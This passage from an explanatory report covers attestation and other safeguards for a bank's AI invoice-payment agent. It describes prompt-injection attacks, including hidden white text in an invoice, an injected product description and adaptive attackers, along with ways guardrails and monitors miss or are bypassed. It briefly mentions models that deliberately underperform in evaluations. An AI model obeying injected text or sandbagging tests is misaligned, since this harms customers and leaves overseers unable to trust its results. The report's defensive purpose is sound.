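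Long-lived certificates undermine this approach. Trzupek's slides from the certificate company DigiCert, *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, show a deployment log in which a certificate tied to attestation measurements appears to last 90 days, about 130,000 times as long as MITRE's default interval. A party that accepts such a certificate without checking for revocation learns little about the machine's current state.

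The payment credential is easier to revoke because the bank both issues and accepts it. The payment service can check the credential's status in the bank's database before every payment. Revoking it at the silence limit would cut the 420 seconds in the example to 120.

Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a machine after a failure instead of repairing it, since a repaired machine may still contain something that doesn't show up in the evidence. The replacement has to pass a full attestation and can't reuse the old machine's credentials.

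Some failures will be false alarms, like those *PRA-TLS* reports after operating system updates. Keylime's documentation warns that an attacker could also trigger failures deliberately, and that these could cascade through systems that act on the verdicts. If many agents fail at once, the bank should keep withholding credentials but have a person investigate before it deletes machines or replaces keys.

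### What to do with a half-finished payment

An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Trzupek discusses an MRI scanner whose diagnostic model loses its key when attestation fails. He recommends enforcing the attestation verdict when the machine starts and when it requests a key, not while a patient is in the scanner. He also recommends defining a safe fallback.

A payment has similar safe points. The bank can stop it cleanly before sending the money, but an interruption after that may leave nobody sure whether the supplier was paid.

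| State of the payment when attestation fails | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| The agent has a credential but has requested no payment | Cancel the credential |
| The bank has the request but hasn't sent the money | Hold the payment for a person to review |
| The bank has sent the money | Record the outcome, and try to recall the payment if the account is wrong |

The bank's own payment service should carry out the transfer, so it can finish or cancel the transaction without the agent. It should also record the numbers of each customer's paid and pending invoices. The replacement agent can then check an invoice's status, and the bank can refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

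If the agent passed a check at 12:00:00 and failed one at 12:01:00, the bank also has to review every payment the agent requested in that minute. It may need to review earlier payments too, because an earlier check could have missed the attack.

### Refusing or continuing when the verifier is down

A verifier outage gives the bank no verdict, which is different from a failure. The agent may be healthy, but the bank can't tell.

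If the bank refuses to issue credentials while its verifier is down, healthy agents can't pay. A short delay does little harm for invoices, which are usually due in days or weeks. If the bank keeps issuing credentials without checking, a compromised agent can keep obtaining them. Under the earlier assumption of one $2,000 credential per second, a 30-minute outage would expose the bank to a loss of $3.6 million. An attacker who knows that the bank stops checking during an outage might also cause one on purpose.

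The bank should therefore refuse new payment credentials during an outage and queue the invoices. An agent that can only look up payment statuses could continue on its last good result until that result expires. For a very urgent payment, a member of staff could approve the account and amount without relying on the agent.

A second verifier in another location makes outages rarer. When service returns, the bank should re-check each agent before it gets a credential, starting with those that have urgent payments waiting.

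### Keylime: repeated TPM checks in practice

*Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016) introduced Keylime, now an open-source project. AFCEA, a trade association, reports that the state of Massachusetts and IBM have adopted it, and SUSE (2025) publishes a guide to running it on one of its Linux systems.

A Keylime program on each machine registers the TPM's keys with a server called the registrar. At set intervals, the verifier requests a TPM quote and checks it against the machine's boot log and IMA log, as described earlier. If a machine fails this check, the verifier notifies other systems, which can revoke the machine's keys.

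In the original design, Keylime also controls the key that a new machine needs to decrypt its start-up data. The machine's owner splits the key K into two parts by choosing a random number V and calculating

U = K XOR V

XOR compares two binary numbers and gives 1 wherever their digits differ, so if K is 1011 and V is 0110, their XOR, U, is 1101. The owner sends U to the machine, and the verifier sends V only after the machine passes attestation. The machine then XORs U and V to recover K, which the verifier cannot do because it never has U. The machine keeps U in its TPM but discards V, so after a reboot it has to pass again to get V.

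Schear and colleagues found that requesting and checking one quote took about 110 milliseconds with a virtual TPM and 781 milliseconds with a physical TPM, which needed most of that time to sign the quote. Detection can't be faster than this, and the interval between checks can make it much slower. If checks run every 60 seconds, a violation could go unnoticed for a minute.

One verifier on a dedicated server handled up to 2,500 quotes a second, which would be enough to check 150,000 machines once a minute. The test simulated the larger fleet with about 500 machines that returned ready-made quotes, so it measured the verifier's capacity, not its performance in a real deployment. In a test of a verifier outside the cloud, the rate fell from 937 quotes a second to 141 as the network's round-trip time rose from 4 to 150 milliseconds. The lower rate would still be enough to check about 8,000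 machines once a minute.

Later tests used other set-ups. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected an unlisted script in under a second. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a paper on detecting cheating in Linux games, reports that Keylime took about 12 seconds to attest a machine the first time and under three seconds for each repeat.

The verifier normally contacts each machine, but the software firm's firewall may block the connection. Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* describes an experimental alternative in which the machine contacts the verifier. It allows a machine to stay silent for up to five times the verifier's interval, compared with twice the interval in the MITRE draft. With a 60-second interval, the limit would be 300 seconds, and a 300-second credential that can't be revoked could extend access to 600 seconds. A machine that exceeds the limit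 has to register again or wait for an administrator, so a long network fault can also lock out healthy machines.

Keylime checks boot logs, IMA logs and TPM registers. It doesn't inspect the memory of running programs, so it wouldn't detect the attack on the PDF reader unless the attacker also loaded an unapproved file. According to its documentation, it has no specific support for TEEs.

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that adds such support. The prototype runs a virtual TPM inside an AMD confidential virtual machine and replaces the TPM manufacturer's certificate with the processor's attestation report. The only significant change to Keylime was in how the verifier decides whether a TPM is genuine. The bank could use a similar design for the invoice agent, but it would need to tie each quote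 to a specific virtual machine. According to Keylime's documentation, a malicious hypervisor could otherwise clone a machine along with its virtual TPM and mix up the two machines' quotes.

Each new Keylime result normally replaces the last. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes an extension that keeps a permanent record, so a third party can replay an old check. If a customer disputes a payment months later, the bank could use that record to show what the machine reported at the time.

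## What an approved image does not show about the agent's behaviour

Suppose one of the customer's real suppliers does $900 of work and sends an invoice for $1,900. The invoice contains a false statement, in white text on a white background, that the customer's finance manager has approved a $1,000 surcharge. A person wouldn't notice the text, but the agent's PDF reader extracts it. The invoice agent is running its approved image on a genuine processor, and its evidence is fresh and belongs to the bank's connection. The supplier's account is on the customer's signed list, so the account-number check passes too. The model accepts the surcharge, the runtime requests a payment of $1,900, and the bank makes it.

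All the evidence in this case is accurate. The hidden text is a prompt injection, which is text an attacker adds to a model's input to change what the model does. It works without altering the weights, the system prompt or any other measured file.

Identity checks don't expose a supplier that overcharges or bills twice either, because the supplier is entitled to send invoices. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, calls this first-party fraud, meaning that the authorised party causes the loss. Both practices are long established in card payments, but automated suppliers can now attempt them much faster.

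### Why one image can behave in different ways

*Who Governs the Machine?* argues that attesting a program effectively attests its behaviour if the code is fixed and always runs the same way. But an agent's actions depend on a model's reasoning, which nobody can fully specify when the machine takes the measurement. Two copies of the approved invoice agent can act differently because they read different invoices or saved different notes in memory. They can even differ on the same invoice, because the model generates text partly at random.

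In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested a shopping agent that uses Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Under this protocol, the user signs "mandates" that fix what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. When the researchers hid an instruction in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. They also tried to persuade the agent to reveal another customer's data. It did so in two of ten trials, partly attempted it in three, and leaked nothing in the other five. The study was small and used a single older model, but it shows that the same software can resist an attack in one trial and fail in another. The signatures on the mandates remained valid throughout because they protect a purchase from changes after approval but do not protect the reasoning that led to it.

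A stronger model lowers the risk but does not remove it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often, and newer models may do better. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 139 attempts would give about an even chance that at least one would work.

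The bank can't use a filter that rejects every claim like the supplier's, because some are true. Finance managers do approve surcharges, and suppliers do mention the approval on invoices. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a proof based on this problem. In it, an agent has exactly the same information in two situations, but the approval is genuine in one and forged in the other. Whatever its policy, the agent must pay with the same probability in both, so making it pay fewer fraudulent invoices also makes it block more honest ones.

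The proof applies only to claims that the agent can't verify. If the runtime can look up the customer's purchase order, the two situations no longer look the same. Without such a check, the weakness can be severe. In one experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model attack an email assistant and revise the attack message after each failure. The attacker's success rate rose from under 1% to 96.7%, and its most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user.

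### Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting that a filter ran

One response is to attest a safety check as well as the software. Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for developers who want to keep an agent's prompts secret but show users that a public guardrail screens the agent.

1. A public wrapper program that contains the guardrail starts in a TEE, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE does not measure.
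3. The wrapper passes the user's message to the agent and applies the guardrail.
4. The TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the message and the response.
5. The user compares the measurement with the one expected for the public code and recalculates the hash.

A valid signature shows that this guardrail ran when the agent produced this response. As with the payment binding described earlier, nobody can attach the proof to a different response.

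The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing a proof took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the TEE keeps the whole guardrail program and its operating system in memory.

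A response can carry a valid proof that a guardrail ran and still be harmful, because the guardrail can miss the problem. Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of the false statements. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

The paper also describes two ways a dishonest developer could exploit the design. The guardrail's code is public, so the developer can practise against it in private until a harmful response gets through. The unmeasured agent runs in the same TEE as the guardrail, so a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent run commands and bypass the guardrail. The paper suggests letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

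In the experiments, the models the guardrails used ran on other companies' servers. The proof covers the code that requested a verdict but not the server that produced it, and the researchers leave users to decide whether to trust that server.

The $1,900 invoice contains nothing that a harmful-content filter is designed to flag. The bank needs a guardrail that compares the amount with the purchase order, and ordinary code can do that more reliably than a language model.

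### AEGIS: comparing actions with the authorised job

Li and colleagues built AEGIS, a supercomputer system that checks what an agent does rather than what it says. They assume that an attacker has hijacked an agent with valid credentials, so each action passes the usual access controls.

Before a job starts, AEGIS creates a profile of what the job needs, including files, network addresses, tools and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

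While the job runs, a program in the kernel records events such as opening a file, connecting to an address and starting another program. Once a second, it sends a signed summary to a verifier, which compares the events with the profile. The verifier also looks for agents that pass data to each other through shared files. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

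The researchers ran four kinds of attack three times each on a single server, and AEGIS detected all 12. The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds, mainly because they started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. By the time AEGIS raised an alert, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine. That is a tiny part of a scientific dataset, but a payment request can fit into 519 bytes, so the bank needs a check that runs before the request takes effect.

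On the same attack records, network filtering, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks, and a system that analysed each agent separately detected none. The researchers designed both AEGIS and the attacks, so the results don't show how AEGIS would handle an attacker who had studied it.

AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, which is encouraging. But even if those actions were a random sample of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

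Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the profile, and they recommend human review of profiles where security matters most. AEGIS also relies on an honest kernel and job scheduler. It would probably not stop the supplier's fraud unless the profile limited the payment amount, because overpaying an approved supplier uses the same files, addresses and tools as paying the right amount.

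### Agent Trust Infrastructure: a correct configuration that still follows hidden instructions

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* directly compares replacing part of an agent with misleading it. The designers simulated 14 attacks on agents that handle student records. They ran most attacks 75 times, three times with each combination of five models and five wordings. The table shows the results for a replaced model and an edited system prompt, described earlier, alongside those for two other attacks.

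| Attack | Stopped without the checks | Stopped with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Edit the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replace a tool | 79% | 100% |
| Hide an instruction in an adviser's notes | 51% | 52% |

Comparing the model, tools and prompt with approved versions stopped every replacement but made no difference to prompt injection. Injections failed only when the model didn't follow the hidden instruction. Two of the five models followed it in every trial, while another resisted it in 93% of trials. The designers state that none of their checks targets prompt injection.

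The figures are approximate. Five language models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and four of them were also being tested. Even for attacks that the checks didn't address, results varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between set-ups. The simulation checked the configuration only once, when a request first arrived.

The scheme also has rules for individual tool calls. One rule, which forbids processing the same transaction twice, raised the success rate against repeated requests from 15% to 75%. It missed some repeats because it relied on a transaction number, which some models left out. The bank can close this gap by refusing any payment request without an invoice number.

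### Attesting a test result

If nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from its files, the bank could ask for test results instead. It then needs to know that somebody ran the stated test on the model it is dealing with. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove this even if the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other.

The owner and the auditor each check that a TEE is running the agreed software. The owner then sends the TEE the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A public log records the statement. Later, the TEE that serves users loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the statement, and each reply can carry a signed link to the audit.

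Running the audit inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents the model's owner from inventing a score or testing one model and deploying another, and it catches accidental mix-ups. The owner never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them. The owner and the auditor both have to trust the hardware's maker. They can repeat the audit on several makers' hardware, but then a flaw in any one TEE could expose the model or the questions.

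The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It processed 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at 12 cents per 100,000 on a GPU without a TEE. The researchers expect GPUs that support confidential computing to reduce the extra cost sharply.

The model had to be compressed to fit into the TEE. The design lets an owner audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the compressed model is a valid approximation. But on a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, while the full model answered 58.9%. A bank that relies on an audit score should insist that it comes from the exact model in use.

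Even then, the score describes only the tested situations. A test of the model alone doesn't include the invoice agent's system prompt, tools or memory. If the complete agent handled 500 test invoices without a wrong payment, its true error rate on similar invoices could still be about 0.6%. A model might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations.

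Attackers also choose their invoices after studying the agent, while most tests use fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that had blocked every attack in a standard set when it protected an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When an automated attacker adapted its wording after seeing which attempts worked, 28% of its attacks succeeded. An attested score of zero successful attacks, though accurate for the standard set, would have understated the risk.

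If the firm wants to keep its code private, a language model inside a TEE could review it, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests. The bank would then depend on that model to detect a missing account-number check.

### A necessary base or a false assurance

One view is that attestation has to come first because the other controls run on the attested software. The guardrail, the account-number check and the agent's action log are all programs on a machine that the software firm controls. If the firm can replace the image unnoticed, it can remove all of them.

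This is true of controls on the agent's machine, but the bank also has controls elsewhere. If its own payment service refuses any transfer over $2,000, that limit applies to every agent, attested or not. A bank that can enforce all its important rules on its own servers needs attestation much less.

The opposing worry is that people will mistake valid evidence for proof of safety. Some organisations encourage this by using "attestation" more broadly. RAND, for example, defines it as assurances about a system's properties, such as an AI model's performance, fairness and robustness. A hardware measurement establishes none of these. If the software firm truthfully advertised an "attested agent", customers could still wrongly expect it to pay only correct invoices.

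The bank still needs attestation, because without it the bank couldn't tell whether the agent still checks account numbers. Since an approved image doesn't show how the agent will behave, the attestation result should name the approved version and the checks it contains, and avoid words such as "safe" or "trusted".

### Limits, logs and human approval

The supplier's fraud succeeds because the invoice is the only evidence that anyone approved the surcharge. The most direct remedy is for the customer to send its purchase orders to the bank separately, so the agent can't alter them. The bank's payment service can then apply its own rules.

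| Rule | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The amount must not exceed the purchase order | The false $1,000 surcharge | An inflated purchase order |
| Each invoice number can be paid only once | A duplicate invoice | The same work billed under a new number |
| Payments to each supplier have a monthly limit | A large false bill split into small ones | Overcharging below the limit |
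| A person must approve any exception | A false claim of approval in an invoice | A mistake by that person |

Some evidence suggests that such limits hold up better than filters. Ma and colleagues tested five defences that had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent. The adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user let the material the agent was reading determine what it should do. "Pay invoice 1182, up to $900" is therefore a safer instruction than "do whatever today's emails ask".

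Two recent designs enforce limits outside the model. In *AGATE* (2026), the operator declares what an agent may do, and ordinary code makes each decision. Text the agent reads can never grant permission. The system also keeps a record linking repeated requests, which the bank would need for its monthly limits. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) allows an action only if its details, its effect and this particular use of the tool are each authorised separately. For the invoice agent, permission to pay the supplier wouldn't automatically cover an amount copied from the supplier's invoice. The paper states that its checks don't make the task itself correct.

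Logs help the bank find what the limits miss. The bank shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its work, because attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' contest usually had to both cause a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final response. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a record that links each action to its authorisation and its effects, so an auditor can check whether a run stayed within its limits. The bank should keep its own copy of such a record. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, linked and signed log entries revealed any edit but not the removal of the latest entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

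Human approval works only if the request reaches the person through a channel that the agent can't imitate. The approver should see the invoice and the purchase order side by side, not a summary written by a misled agent. Requests must also be few enough for the person to read each one. *Who Governs the Machine?* warns that attackers may flood reviewers with requests until the reviewers stop checking carefully. If one supplier suddenly causes dozens of exceptions, the bank should suspend payments to that supplier instead of asking someone to approve each exception.
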